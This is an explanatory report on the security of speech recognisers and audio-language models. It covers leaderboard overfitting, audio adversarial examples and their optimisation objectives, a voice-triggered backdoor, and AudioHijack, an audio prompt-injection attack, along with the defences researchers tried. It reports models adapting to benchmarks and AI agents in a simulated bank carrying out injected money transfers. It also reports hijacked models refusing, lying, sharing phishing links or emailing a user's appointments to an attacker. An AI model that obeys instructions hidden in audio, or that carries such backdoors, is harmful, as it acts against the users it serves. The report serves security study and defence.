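Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a separate comparison that includes more commercial systems. Half of the score comes from the company's own recordings of speech addressed to voice assistants, and half from public recordings with corrected transcripts. In early 2026, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 led with a word error rate of 2.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*.

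In September, StepAudio 3 ASR, from the Chinese company StepFun, took first place with an error rate of 1.7 percent, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot*. But in late November, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed StepAudio 3 ASR at 2.5 percent. Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview had the lowest error rate, at 1.7 percent, followed by Scribe v3 at 1.9 percent.

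Small differences in error rate on such a list mean little. The November list includes three companies' versions of Whisper large-v3, which all run the same model but have error rates of 4.1, 4.5 and 10.1 percent. The two leaderboards also use different recordings, so a fall from 5.4 percent on one to 1.7 percent on the other isn't evidence of progress.

### When a low score misleads

Some recognisers also score well partly because they have adapted to the tests. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, examined 11 open models on VoxPopuli, a public set of speeches from the European Parliament. About 3 percent of the words in its official transcripts appear to be wrong, so a recogniser that transcribed every word correctly would have an error rate of about 3 percent.

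The six models with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli reproduced between 18 and 30 percent of the mistakes in the official transcripts. Models with error rates of 6.5 percent or more reproduced at most 10 percent. In one recording, the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the official transcript and six of the models leave out "Thank you".

Lebryk and colleagues also silenced spoken numbers in the recordings. On public audiobook recordings, the best-scoring models wrote the exact missing number in up to about 40 percent of cases. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, their blog post about the research, gives an example from the Parliament set, where models wrote "2011 draft budget" although the year was silent. Context explains some of these guesses, but several models did slightly worse on new recordings of the same kind.

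The sound of a recording, as well as its words, helped trigger this behaviour. When a generic synthetic voice spoke the "Thank you" sentence, all 11 models included the thanks. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of the original recordings made several models stop copying the official mistakes. Adding a clip from VoxPopuli to synthetic speech slightly increased copying, by 4 to 10 percentage points in five models.

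This matters beyond leaderboards because the networks changed their transcript of the first sentence in response to later sound that contained none of its words. A person would write the same words whatever came after. *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes private test recordings that Hugging Face added to its leaderboard in May, a few months before this research appeared. These recordings make it harder to adapt a model to the test, but they too contain only ordinary speech.

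Even an accurate error rate is a poor guide to how a recogniser will handle sounds that someone has constructed on purpose, because a recogniser can behave very differently on different kinds of sound. Whisper large-v3 gets about 96 percent of words right in the better results on the Artificial Analysis list, but it also wrote text for 40.3 percent of the non-speech recordings in the test mentioned earlier.

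Speech makes up a tiny part of the sounds a recogniser could receive. One second of audio has 16,000 samples with 65,536 possible values each, which allows about 10⁷⁷⁰⁰⁰ different recordings. Whisper's 680,000 hours of training speech contain about 2.4 billion seconds. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of the possible recordings would sound like static and many are almost identical. But training teaches a network to transcribe the recordings it receives, and its behaviour on very different sounds is largely a by-product.

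Error rates are also averages over recordings that were not chosen to cause mistakes, whereas an attacker can search for a sound that causes one. A recogniser could transcribe every test recording perfectly and still transcribe a slightly altered version of each as a command.

End-to-end training can make that search easier. To train the network, software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of a transcript. An attacker who has the weights can use the same method to calculate how a small change to each sample of the sound would affect that probability.

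## Neural recognisers: commands hidden in other recordings

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made a neural recogniser transcribe ordinary recordings as any sentence they chose. Their target was Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, an end-to-end recogniser that outputs letters using CTC. People hear the original speech or music with at most a faint disturbance, whereas the sounds Carlini helped to build in 2016 were plainly noise.

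### How a gradient leads to a chosen sentence

CTC gives every text a probability, including texts that fit the recording badly. In the earlier three-frame example, "no" had a probability of 0.486 and "on" had a probability of 0.031. An attacker who wants "on" has to alter the sound until "on" becomes the most probable text.

The attacker measures progress with the CTC loss, which is the negative logarithm of the target's probability and so falls as the target becomes more probable. In the example, the loss is 3.47 for "on" and 0.72 for "no".

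Software then calculates the gradient of this loss. For each sample in the recording, the gradient shows how much the loss would rise or fall if that sample were slightly higher. Only the recording changes, while the network's weights stay fixed.

Tiny changes to a recording can be enough to fool a recogniser because their effects add up. As an invented example, suppose a recording has 16,000 samples, and moving any one of them by one unit changes the loss by 0.001. Moving one sample by 10 units, a tiny part of its range, changes the loss by 0.01. If an attacker moves every sample by 10 units in the direction that lowers the loss, the loss falls by 160. Random noise of the same size raises the loss at some samples and lowers it at others, so its total effect is typically about 1.3. A recogniser can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail on a much weaker change designed to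 fool it.

Real networks aren't this simple, because the gradient itself changes as the sound does. Carlini and Wagner found that a single step along the gradient could spoil a transcript but couldn't produce a chosen sentence. Their software instead took thousands of small steps and recalculated the gradient each time. In general form, it solved this problem:

minimise |δ|² + *c* × CTC loss(*x* + δ, *t*), while the peak of δ stays below a limit τ

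Here *x* is the original recording, δ is the change and *t* is the target text. The first term keeps the change small, and the constant *c* sets the relative weight of the target text. Whenever the software finds a change that works, it lowers the loudness limit and searches again, until it can't find a quieter one.

The 2016 attack on Sphinx built its sound one frame at a time. This attack adjusts the whole recording at once and calculates the gradient through feature extraction as well as the network.

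### What DeepSpeech wrote

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings of speech and chose 10 wrong sentences as targets for each. In all 1,000 cases they found a change to the recording that made DeepSpeech transcribe it exactly as the target. The peak of the change was on average 31 decibels below the peak of the recording, or about one thirty-fifth of its height. They compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking.

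The average conceals a wide range, from 15 to 45 decibels below the recording in 95 percent of cases. At 15 decibels below, the change has more than a sixth of the recording's height. The loudness also depended on the task:

| Task | Average peak of the change, relative to the recording |
|---|---|
| Make speech transcribe as nothing | below −45 dB |
| Make speech transcribe as a chosen sentence, with the simplest decoding | −38 dB |
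| Make speech transcribe as a chosen sentence | −31 dB |
| Make classical music transcribe as a chosen sentence | −20 dB |
| Make speech transcribe as 50 characters per second | −18 dB |

The −38 dB changes worked reliably only when DeepSpeech took the most probable symbol at each frame. With a more thorough search, the transcript often came close to the target but didn't match it exactly. DeepSpeech writes at most one character per frame, which limits it to fifty characters per second, about three times the pace of someone who says "turn on the light" in a second.

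Each extra character in the target phrase required a change about 0.1 decibels louder. Longer recordings made the attack easier. Carlini and Wagner suggest this is because a long recording already contains many sounds the attacker can use, and suppressing the others takes less change than creating new ones.

The attack requires access to the network's weights, and each altered recording took about an hour to compute on one graphics processor. DeepSpeech received the recordings as files, and the attack failed when they were played through a loudspeaker. The peak of a change is a rough guide to how audible it is, and Carlini and Wagner didn't run a listening test.

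Such changes can leave the speaker's voice recognisable. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, altered recordings of up to 109 speakers so that DeepSpeech transcribed them as each of 16 phrases. Two speaker-recognition systems, set to accept one stranger in a thousand, then compared the altered recordings with the originals. Both systems always matched the speaker for short commands such as "open the door", but they matched the speaker only 44 to 75 percent of the time for the longest phrases. A short command hidden in a recording of the owner could therefore pass a voice check, as Abdullah and colleagues' distorted commands did.

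### Hiding the change under louder sounds

A loud sound can make a quieter one close to it in pitch hard to hear, an effect called auditory masking. Someone might easily hear a soft 1,000-hertz tone in a silent room but miss it beside a loud 1,050-hertz tone. A loud sound can also mask quieter ones that come shortly after it, and even some that come just before.

MP3 compression depends on masking. The software estimates how loud a sound at each frequency and moment must be for people to hear it over everything else. It can then make the file smaller by discarding sounds below this threshold.

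A recogniser's features imitate the way people distinguish pitches, but they don't leave out sounds masked by louder ones. Suppose the attacker adds a wave at the same frequency as a loud one in the recording, with a tenth of its height. The energy at that frequency goes up by 21 percent (1.1² = 1.21) if the two waves rise and fall together, or down by 19 percent (0.9² = 0.81) if they oppose each other. Either change is less than one decibel, which people would barely notice, but it shifts the features the network receives.

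A team at Ruhr-Universität Bochum used the MP3 thresholds in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*. They attacked a version of Kaldi with the hybrid design, which combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model. They also partly reverse-engineered an Amazon Echo's software and found signs that it used Kaldi too. Their attack software scaled down each change to the recording wherever people would be likely to hear it. It also calculated in advance which stretch of the recording best suited each phoneme of the command.

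Staying near the thresholds made the attack harder. Without the thresholds, Kaldi's word error rate against the *attacker's* text was 1.4 percent, so nearly every word came out as planned. With them, the error rate rose to 64 percent, and better timing reduced it to 36 percent. When the software ran for longer, it found an exact match in 91 to 98 of every 100 attempts, depending on the type of recording and how strictly it applied the thresholds. The 98 came from a setting that let the change exceed the thresholds considerably.

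In the listening test, 22 people transcribed recordings through headphones in a soundproof room. None was a native English speaker, and the sentences were difficult. Their word error rate was 12.59 percent for the originals and 12.61 percent for the altered versions, and nobody wrote down a hidden command. When the researchers played only the difference between the two versions, nobody recognised any speech in it.

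That test measured whether people could follow the original speech, which they can do while still noticing an odd noise behind it. In a second test, the 27 people whose answers counted usually rated the sound quality of the altered recordings below that of the originals, although masking clearly helped. The ratings were closest for a recording of birds, and in general the team found it easier to hide commands in music than in speech.

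*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) applied masking to an attack on Lingvo, an end-to-end recogniser with an attention decoder. The software first found a quiet change that made Lingvo produce the chosen sentence, much as Carlini and Wagner's had done with their target. It then reshaped the change to fit under the masking thresholds, even if that made parts of it stronger. All 1,000 altered recordings produced the chosen sentence exactly, whereas Lingvo got only 59 percent of the original sentences completely right.

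The researchers recruited 80 people online for three listening tests, and kept 77 of them:

| Test | Unaltered recording | Change with masking | Carlini and Wagner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Judged it identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |
| Picked the original as more natural | – | 66% | 82% |

The first test is closest to a real attack, since a victim hears only the altered version. In that test, the difference between 19 and 23 percent could be chance. In the third test, people heard both versions and scored above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so they could sometimes tell them apart. A listener who knew a song very well might have a similar advantage, but none of the tests measured that.

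### From a file to a room

Most of these results do not hold when the sound has to cross a room. If one wall sends back a reflection half as strong as the direct sound, along a path 3.4 metres longer, the reflection arrives about 10 milliseconds late. At 1,000 hertz the two waves rise and fall together, making the total 1.5 times as strong as the direct sound, but at 1,050 hertz they oppose each other, making it half as strong. A real room adds many more reflections, and the pattern changes when the microphone moves.

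Ordinary speech survives being played aloud and re-recorded fairly well because the broad peaks in its spectrum remain. A hidden command depends on thousands of small changes to the recording that must all push the network towards the same output. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone alter the strength and timing of these changes, and many of them start to cancel each other out. The recogniser may also split the audio into frames at points the attacker didn't plan for.

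Qin and colleagues measured the effect in simulated rooms. Neither Carlini and Wagner's changes nor their own masked ones worked there at all. They then had the software minimise the average loss over many random rooms, instead of the loss for the original file:

minimise the average, over rooms *r*, of loss(*r*(*x* + δ), *t*)

Here *r*(*x* + δ) is the altered recording as a microphone in room *r* would pick it up. This raised the success rate to between 63 and 65 percent in rooms the software hadn't used in its search, but listeners heard noise in all of these recordings. Adding masking lowered the success rate to about 50 percent, and listeners still heard noise 83 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for unaltered recordings.

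Other attacks from 2018 worked through real loudspeakers, but their changes to the recordings were easy to hear. Qin and colleagues describe one that hid commands in songs and altered the songs considerably, and another that worked with phrases of two or three words. In one case, the second attack's change was louder than the original recording.

The problem remained in March 2026. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, played altered recordings through a small portable loudspeaker to a laptop's microphone. The search for the alterations accounted for more than 700 simulated rooms, the limits of ordinary loudspeakers and microphones, random shifts in timing, and masking. In the best result, wav2vec 2.0 produced the exact target text in 4 of 10 playbacks, with an average word error rate of 9 percent against the target.

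Without the simulated rooms, the attack never produced the target, and the word error rate rose to 87 percent. Leaving out masking also reduced the successes to zero, with an error rate of 44 percent. This surprised Protopopov, who had expected masking to weaken the attack. The difference may come from search time, since the software spent 11.5 hours on the version with masking and only one hour on the version without. Each result comes from ten playbacks of one recording, so small differences between them mean little.

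The change was still audible as noise. Protopopov had applied only part of the intended masking, because stricter masking took exponentially more time. The paper does not report the distance to the microphone or the level of background noise, so its results are weak evidence of how the attack would work in a living room.

### Why a hidden command often fails on another recogniser

An attacker who can't get a product's weights might alter a recording for a public recogniser and hope that it also works on the product. In the invented example with 16,000 samples, if a second recogniser is just as sensitive but half the samples must change in the opposite direction to lower its loss, the contributions cancel and the loss hardly moves. If the directions agree for 60 percent of the samples, the loss falls by (0.6 − 0.4) × 160 = 32 instead of 160. That might be enough to disturb the transcript,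 but to produce a chosen sentence the attacker must get every word right.

Such transfer is common with images, but rare between the recognisers that *SoK* covered. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggests that the failed changes fitted DeepSpeech too closely, an alternative to the explanation that the models differ. It argues that sturdier changes would carry over better. Its evidence includes CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music. The search for these songs allowed for random noise, and songs made for Kaldi then also worked on a recogniser from the Chinese company iFlytek. Transfer to a commercial system is therefore possible, but success on one service is weak evidence about Alexa or Siri.

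Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found much more transfer among newer networks. They altered 85 recordings to fool wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT at the same time, and used a third network to choose the version of each change that seemed likeliest to carry over. They then tried the recordings on 12 other recognisers:

| Recognisers tested | Number | Match with the attacker's text |
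|---|---|---|
| Learned first from similar audiobook recordings without transcripts | 6 | 50–81% |
| Learned first from other or more varied recordings without transcripts | 2 | 20–22% |
| Never learned from recordings without transcripts | 4 | 6–8% |

The last column is 100 percent minus the word error rate against the attacker's text. A score of 50 percent therefore means that the recogniser transcribed roughly half the words as the attacker intended, not that half the commands worked. An assistant might do nothing useful with half a command.

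To find the cause, the team trained several wav2vec 2.0 networks without the first stage of learning from untranscribed audio. Changes made for the ordinary versions barely affected these networks. Olivier and colleagues think that a targeted change can transfer between two networks only when they respond to similar features, and that learning from untranscribed audio leads different networks to do so. This stage also makes recognisers more accurate, which is why developers use it.

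### Spoiling a transcript instead of choosing it

Some of the most dramatic recent figures come from attacks that only try to make the transcript wrong, which is much easier than forcing a chosen command. A wrong transcript can still make an assistant miss a command or corrupt the record of a meeting.

*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attack of this kind on live speech. An attacker can't alter words already spoken or hear those still to come. The system therefore transcribes the first few seconds of speech and uses a large language model to predict how the sentence will continue. A second network uses the audio and the predicted text to create three seconds of interference. At best, the attack raised wav2vec 2.0's word error rate from 2 to 36 percent. White noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

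The 36 percent error rate depends on the interference starting the instant the system stops listening, but creating the interference took about 0.6 seconds on average. With delays of half a second and one second, the same set-up reached error rates of 16 and 19 percent. The language model added about 12 percentage points on average without a delay, but only about 2.5 with these delays. Replacing the model's prediction with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming words usually made the attack weaker, so accurate prediction can't fully explain the model's contribution.

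The researchers ran everything on recorded files, without a loudspeaker or a listening test, and limited the interference to a tenth of the speech's average strength. Interference made for wav2vec 2.0 also raised HuBERT's error rate from 2 to 19 percent. A small version of Whisper stayed within about 1.5 points of its usual 4 percent error rate. That fits Olivier and colleagues' explanation, since Whisper learned from transcribed speech, but Whisper also differs from the other two networks in its input and in how it writes text.

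Whisper is more vulnerable to changes made for Whisper itself. Many organisations take a public recogniser, train it further on their own recordings, and keep the resulting weights private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this secrecy protects these recognisers. They altered recordings using only the public versions of four recognisers, two of them Whisper models, then gave the recordings to versions trained further on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The average word error rate rose from 16.4 to 92.6 percent, and the attack still worked after up to 1,000 hours of further training.

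The researchers also developed a form of training that reduced the 92.6 percent to 27.8. They tested only attacks that spoil the transcript, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could force a chosen command on a private version. It does mean that a company can't treat its recogniser as a true black box if anyone can download the model it started from.

### A weakness added in training

The attacks so far alter a sound, but a backdoor attack alters the recogniser itself so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. In *You Are the Trigger* (October 2026), Krčo, Dodd and colleagues used a person's natural voice as the trigger. The attacker needs access to the model during training, but never has to play a sound near the victim or tamper with the victim's recordings.

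Krčo and colleagues trained recognisers to produce a chosen output for one voice and transcribe everyone else as usual. In the main test they used two minutes of real recordings of a well-known actor, plus synthesised imitations of the actor's voice. The attack exploits information about who is speaking, which a recogniser doesn't need to keep to transcribe speech. A simple probe could distinguish the target's voice from others with about 98 percent accuracy using values from the last encoder layer of the altered Whisper model.

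On new recordings of the actor, Whisper-medium output the planted phrase instead of a transcript 90.2 percent of the time, and NVIDIA's Parakeet did so 97.0 percent of the time. For other speakers in the same collection, the rates were 1.7 percent and zero. When the backdoor targeted four other actors, it worked on Whisper less often, between 50 and 68 percent of the time, and some people with similar voices triggered it by accident.

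The altered Whisper also became less accurate, with its word error rate rising from 6.7 to 13.2 percent on one standard test. A buyer who compared it with the original might become suspicious. Parakeet's error rate rose by no more than 1.6 points on any of the three tests.

A planted phrase is easy to notice, so the researchers also tried subtler outputs. They trained Whisper to reverse the meaning of the actor's sentences by adding or removing "not", and it did so in 35 percent of suitable recordings. In another version, Whisper transcribed the actor's words and added an instruction to transfer money. The instruction appeared in 93 percent of the transcripts.

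Krčo and colleagues passed some of these transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank. The agents, which ran on GPT-4o and three Claude models, made the transfer in 48 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model. To the agents, the added sentence looked like part of the user's request, and the transcript contained no trace of the trigger.

Further training on ordinary speech largely removed the backdoor from Whisper. The retrained model responded to the trigger at most 2.3 percent of the time, even when the new recordings didn't include the target's voice. The attack is therefore mainly a danger to people who use a downloaded model without training it further. The backdoor was harder to remove from a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni, which passes audio directly to a language model. Further training on parliamentary speeches reduced the attack's average success rate only from 46 to 32 percent.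 The backdoor disappeared for both voices tested only when the new training data included the targets' own speech with correct transcripts.

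## Audio-language models: hidden instructions in ordinary recordings

In Krčo and colleagues' simulated bank, the false instruction to transfer money appeared in a transcript, so anyone who checked the text could have found it. An audio-language model can answer a recording without first producing a transcript. AudioHijack, the May 2026 attack on Microsoft's and Mistral's models, targets audio-language models. Meng Chen and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and two universities in Singapore, presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in the paper *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*.

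### How sound reaches the language model

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice was a chain of three models. A recogniser transcribed the speech, a large language model wrote a reply, and a speech synthesiser read it out. The language model received only the words, without the tone of voice or background sounds.

An audio-language model feeds sound, in some form, into a language model. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a long list of numbers. Sound can be combined with these tokens in three ways.

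In a discrete design, software compares each short stretch of sound with a fixed set of reference patterns and passes the number of the closest one to the model. These numbers become extra tokens in the model's vocabulary. SpeechGPT has 1,000 of them, while two other models that Chen's team tested have more than 16,300 each. In a continuous design, a small network converts the sound's features directly into lists of numbers like those that represent words. This preserves more detail. A hybrid design uses both methods.

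In all three, the model's input combines the sound with the developer's instructions and anything the user has typed, and the model predicts its reply from all of it. Some models can also call tools. The model writes structured text that names a tool, such as an email program, and the surrounding software runs that tool.

### One channel for data and instructions

Suppose someone gives an assistant a recording of a meeting and asks aloud for a summary. The model should analyse the recording and follow the spoken request, but both arrive as sound. It has to tell them apart using what it learned in training, and it can get this wrong. Planting instructions in material that a model is only supposed to analyse is called indirect prompt injection. Text models have the same weakness when they read web pages or emails.

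Most earlier attacks on audio-language models were jailbreaks, in which users try to get answers that a model's developers have trained it not to give. Such a user controls the whole input and doesn't need to hide the attack. An outsider who controls only a recording has a harder task, because they don't know what the user will ask and the user may be listening. Chen and colleagues found only one earlier study of attacks by outsiders, which demonstrated a few cases on two models using audible changes to the sound.

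Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't necessarily help against an outsider who hides instructions in a recording, because the resulting output may contain nothing forbidden. A polite refusal or an email with someone's appointments, for example, is harmful only if the user didn't ask for it.

### What AudioHijack does

As with other adversarial examples, AudioHijack makes small changes to a recording until the target model starts its reply with text the attacker chose, whatever the user asks. It shapes these changes to sound like the echo of a room.

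An attacker may want only the chosen text itself, such as a false claim. The text can also be a request, which the model may carry out as if it came from the user.

The attacker's main difficulty is not knowing what the user will ask. On Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, recordings prepared for one question produced the intended behaviour 18 to 65 percent of the time when the user asked a different one. Recordings prepared for many questions did so more than 77 percent of the time. According to Futurism, Chen told IEEE Spectrum that preparing a recording takes about half an hour.

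### Thirteen models and six kinds of misbehaviour

The team tested 13 public models, three of them discrete, nine continuous and one hybrid. The attacks tried to make a model do one of six things:

- claim that it couldn't hear the audio
- refuse the user's request
- state a falsehood
- pass on a phishing link
- take on a persona, such as a pirate
- misuse a tool

For the first five, the researchers prepared ten target replies and tested each on every model with 100 requests that the software hadn't used in preparation, for a total of 13,000 trials. Three other language models judged whether each reply showed the intended behaviour. The average success rate was between 84 and 94 percent, depending on the kind of misbehaviour.

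SpeechGPT was the exception, at 15 to 42 percent. The researchers think its small set of sound tokens allows fewer fine adjustments. If so, using few sound tokens would give a model some protection, but the model would also lose detail in ordinary speech.

Only three of the models could use tools, and the researchers gave them web search, file download, a calendar and email. Averaged over these three models, the attack succeeded most often at triggering an unwanted web search (96 percent) and least often at making the model look up the user's appointments and email them to the attacker (79 percent). The paper's headline range of 79 to 96 percent therefore comes from this smaller set of tests.

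The two-step attack's success rate varied widely between models, averaging 79 percent. It worked 95 percent of the time on Ultravox and 83 percent on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59 percent on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

The attack works less often in longer recordings when the altered portion stays the same length. The team altered 15 seconds of audio to make the smallest model respond that it couldn't hear, which worked 97 percent of the time in a one-minute clip and 58 percent in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89 percent.

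### Whether people would notice

Nobody tested whether listeners could hear the attack, although the paper's title calls it imperceptible and Futurism described the sound as "completely undetectable to the human ear". Chen and colleagues relied on calculated measures of sound quality, by which the change was about a thirtieth as strong as the recording.

That figure leaves out the effect of the echo, because the researchers compared each altered recording with a copy of the original that already had a natural echo added. On a standard estimate of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, the altered speech scored 3.16, compared with 2.23 for a more conventional attack. That is clearly better, but it doesn't suggest that the altered recording sounds identical to the echoed original. The change may still go unnoticed, since people hear echoes in many recordings and a victim wouldn't have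 the original for comparison.

### Tests on Microsoft's and Mistral's services

The team also sent altered recordings to three models that Microsoft and Mistral run as online services. They had prepared the recordings on public models and, for each kind of misbehaviour, used 50 trials that had succeeded there. The table shows how often the attack also worked on the online models.

| Intended behaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
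|---|---|---|---|
| Claim not to hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Take on a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The first two services run models whose close equivalents anyone can download. For Voxtral Small, the team used recordings prepared on Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a much smaller language model. The attack then worked less often, especially when the model had to write out an exact link. Chen and colleagues say that attacks still don't transfer well enough between different families of models. An attacker therefore needs the weights of the target or a closely related model, and OpenAI, for example, hasn't published the weights of its current voice models.

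The team sent every recording to the services as a file, so they did not test Futurism's opening scenario, in which a video playing in the background takes over a smart speaker. That attack would have to work after being played through a loudspeaker into a room, and many earlier attacks on neural recognisers did not. Uploaded recordings, online meetings and files that an agent fetches by itself are closer to the test conditions.

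The researchers defined the tools themselves and didn't attack a finished Microsoft product, which supports Microsoft's point that the study tested the model directly. But the study doesn't show how many developers add the further protection that Microsoft says they can.

### Defences that the researchers tried

The simplest defence was to warn the model. The team added a description of the attack to Voxtral-Mini's instructions, with examples of a normal reply and a hijacked one. This lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six kinds of misbehaviour.

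Next, they asked the model to check whether its own reply fitted the user's request. This check caught 28 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4 percent of ordinary replies. It did better on openly malicious replies but missed nearly all the refusals and claims that the model couldn't hear the audio, probably because a model that isn't under attack sometimes gives the same replies.

Two other methods tested whether the model's output was fragile, on the theory that a carefully tuned change to a recording stops working when disturbed. The first hid some of the sound tokens from the model and worked moderately well. Given one altered and one ordinary recording, it would rate the altered one as more suspicious 71 to 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The second, designed for speech recognisers, distorted the audio slightly and scored below 60 percent.

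The best detector used the model's attention, which shifts from the user's request toward the recording when a reply is hijacked. A classifier trained on this pattern caught 93 percent of the attacks, and 98 percent of its alarms were correct. When the researchers modified the attack to shift attention less, the detector caught only 69 percent, and the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points.

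The 98 percent would be much lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. If half the test recordings were attacks, the figures imply a false alarm for about 2 percent of ordinary recordings. A service where one recording in 10,000 is an attack would then get about 200 false alarms for each attack it caught. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which developers who rent a model from another company usually don't have.

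### Attacks that survive compression

Messaging apps, phone calls and streaming services compress audio before a model receives it. Compression discards detail, often including an attacker's changes, so researchers have studied it as a defence, first for transcription and then for audio-language models.

Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues showed in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (May 2026) that compression isn't a reliable defense. Their software searches for changes to the compact form that a compression program produces, rather than to the recording's samples. Other compression programs also tend to keep changes found this way.

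The team tried to make models approve a bank customer's request, recommend a job candidate, or classify music as made by humans or free of copyright problems. These results come from the banking test, which used 50 recordings and moderate compression. The middle column shows an attack that altered the samples directly, using the same preparation and an equally strong change.

| Compression format | New attack on Qwen2-Audio | Direct attack on Qwen2-Audio | New attack on Qwen2.5-Omni |
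|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 88% | 26% | 82% |
| MP3 | 88% | 24% | 82% |
| AAC | 2% | 0% | 66% |

The software had used only Opus in its search, so the MP3 results show that the attack can survive a format it wasn't prepared for. AAC stopped the attack almost completely on one model but not on the other. Very heavy compression also weakened it, with the success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni falling to 36 percent at the lowest Opus setting.

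Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to frequency. The new attack puts 88 percent of its energy below 4,000 hertz, where compression programs preserve the most detail, compared with 70 percent for the direct attack. Within the same frequency range, Opus damages the changes made by both attacks about equally.

The attack's change to the audio is about half as strong as the recording itself, far louder than AudioHijack's. The speech remains intelligible by a standard measure, but a person would probably notice that something was wrong. That matters less when a machine screens job interviews or answers the phone and no person is listening. The attack also requires the target model's weights, doesn't carry over to other models, and has worked only on files. When the job candidates spoke Mandarin instead of English, its success rate before compression fell from 84 to 21 percent.

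### What the main assistants do with sound

ChatGPT's design is the best documented. In July 2026, OpenAI switched ChatGPT Voice to GPT-Live, a model that listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder questions to a separate text model. Its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode, also processed audio within one model but had to wait for the user to finish speaking before responding. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation.

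According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), GPT-Live can't run code and lacks broad access to tools except through the models it passes work to. Thurrott (2026) reported that it also didn't support connected apps or plugins at launch. An attacker who hijacked the voice model would therefore need a second model to accept the false request before much could happen. That is an extra obstacle, but the second model might accept the request unchecked, as the banking agents did in Krčo and colleagues' tests. OpenAI had testers try "audio-specific perturbations" on GPT-Live, but the system card gives no success rates.

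It is less clear whether the language model that handles an Alexa+ request receives sound or a transcript. Amazon describes a system that sends each request to the most suitable model, including its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the newest Echo devices do some speech processing themselves. GeekWire reported in 2025 that Alexa+ used "components" of Nova Sonic, an Amazon speech model that replaces the usual chain with a single model.

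Google offers developers a Gemini model with "native audio" in its name. In *Gemini Live API*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of this model reports that "My wifi doesn't work" was transcribed as "My wife isn't well", but the model replied correctly about the wifi. The reply evidently didn't depend on that transcript. This is one person's report about a developer service, and the Gemini assistant on phones may work differently. This section does not establish how Siri passes sound to its language models, though Apple may have disclosed it.

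### What a transcript is worth

In a chain, where a speech recogniser passes its transcript to a language model, the transcript is all the language model receives from the sound. A hidden command must appear in the transcript before the language model can act on it, so a person or a program can look for it there. The language model may still follow a command in text it should only have summarised, but the transcript will contain a record of that command.

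An audio-language model may also come with a transcript, but the model doesn't have to use it. In OpenAI's older Realtime service, a separate recogniser writes the transcript while the voice model works from the audio. OpenAI tells developers to treat this text as "a rough guide" and warns that it can arrive before or after the reply. An attack tuned to the voice model will often have little effect on a different recogniser, so the transcript could show no sign of the attack.

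That difference could help a defender. If the transcript is an ordinary lecture and the model tries to send an email, the software around the model can block the email. To get past this check, the attacker would also have to fool the separate system that produced the transcript. But as the wifi example shows, transcripts of harmless recordings can also differ from the model's interpretation, so the check could block actions the user wanted.

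Developers can avoid many such disagreements by having the voice model write its own transcript. OpenAI has published a way to do this by running the same model a second time with different instructions, and GPT-Live-1 provides transcripts itself, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). These transcripts may be more faithful, but they are weaker as a security check. AudioHijack works on requests it wasn't prepared for, so it might also work when the model is asked for a transcript. Nobody appears to have tested this.

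A transcript also has to arrive in time to block an action. OpenAI's guide to GPT-Live describes a safeguard that monitors the transcript and tells the voice model to change the subject. This instruction doesn't cancel work that the second model has already started, so the application has to block the action separately.

### Limits on what the assistant can do

Voxtral-Mini generated requests for confirmation, but no outside software enforced them, and the attack still succeeded in 59 percent of trials. Software outside the model can require confirmation every time. OpenAI advises developers to set clear boundaries for confirmation before a voice agent changes anything. Under its GPT-Live guide, the application is responsible for checking permissions and confirmations before it runs a developer's own tools.

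A tap on a screen is a safer form of confirmation than a spoken "yes", which reaches the assistant through the same audio channel that the attacker is already using. The screen also has to show the action and its recipient, since a user who expects to send an email may approve one with the wrong address.

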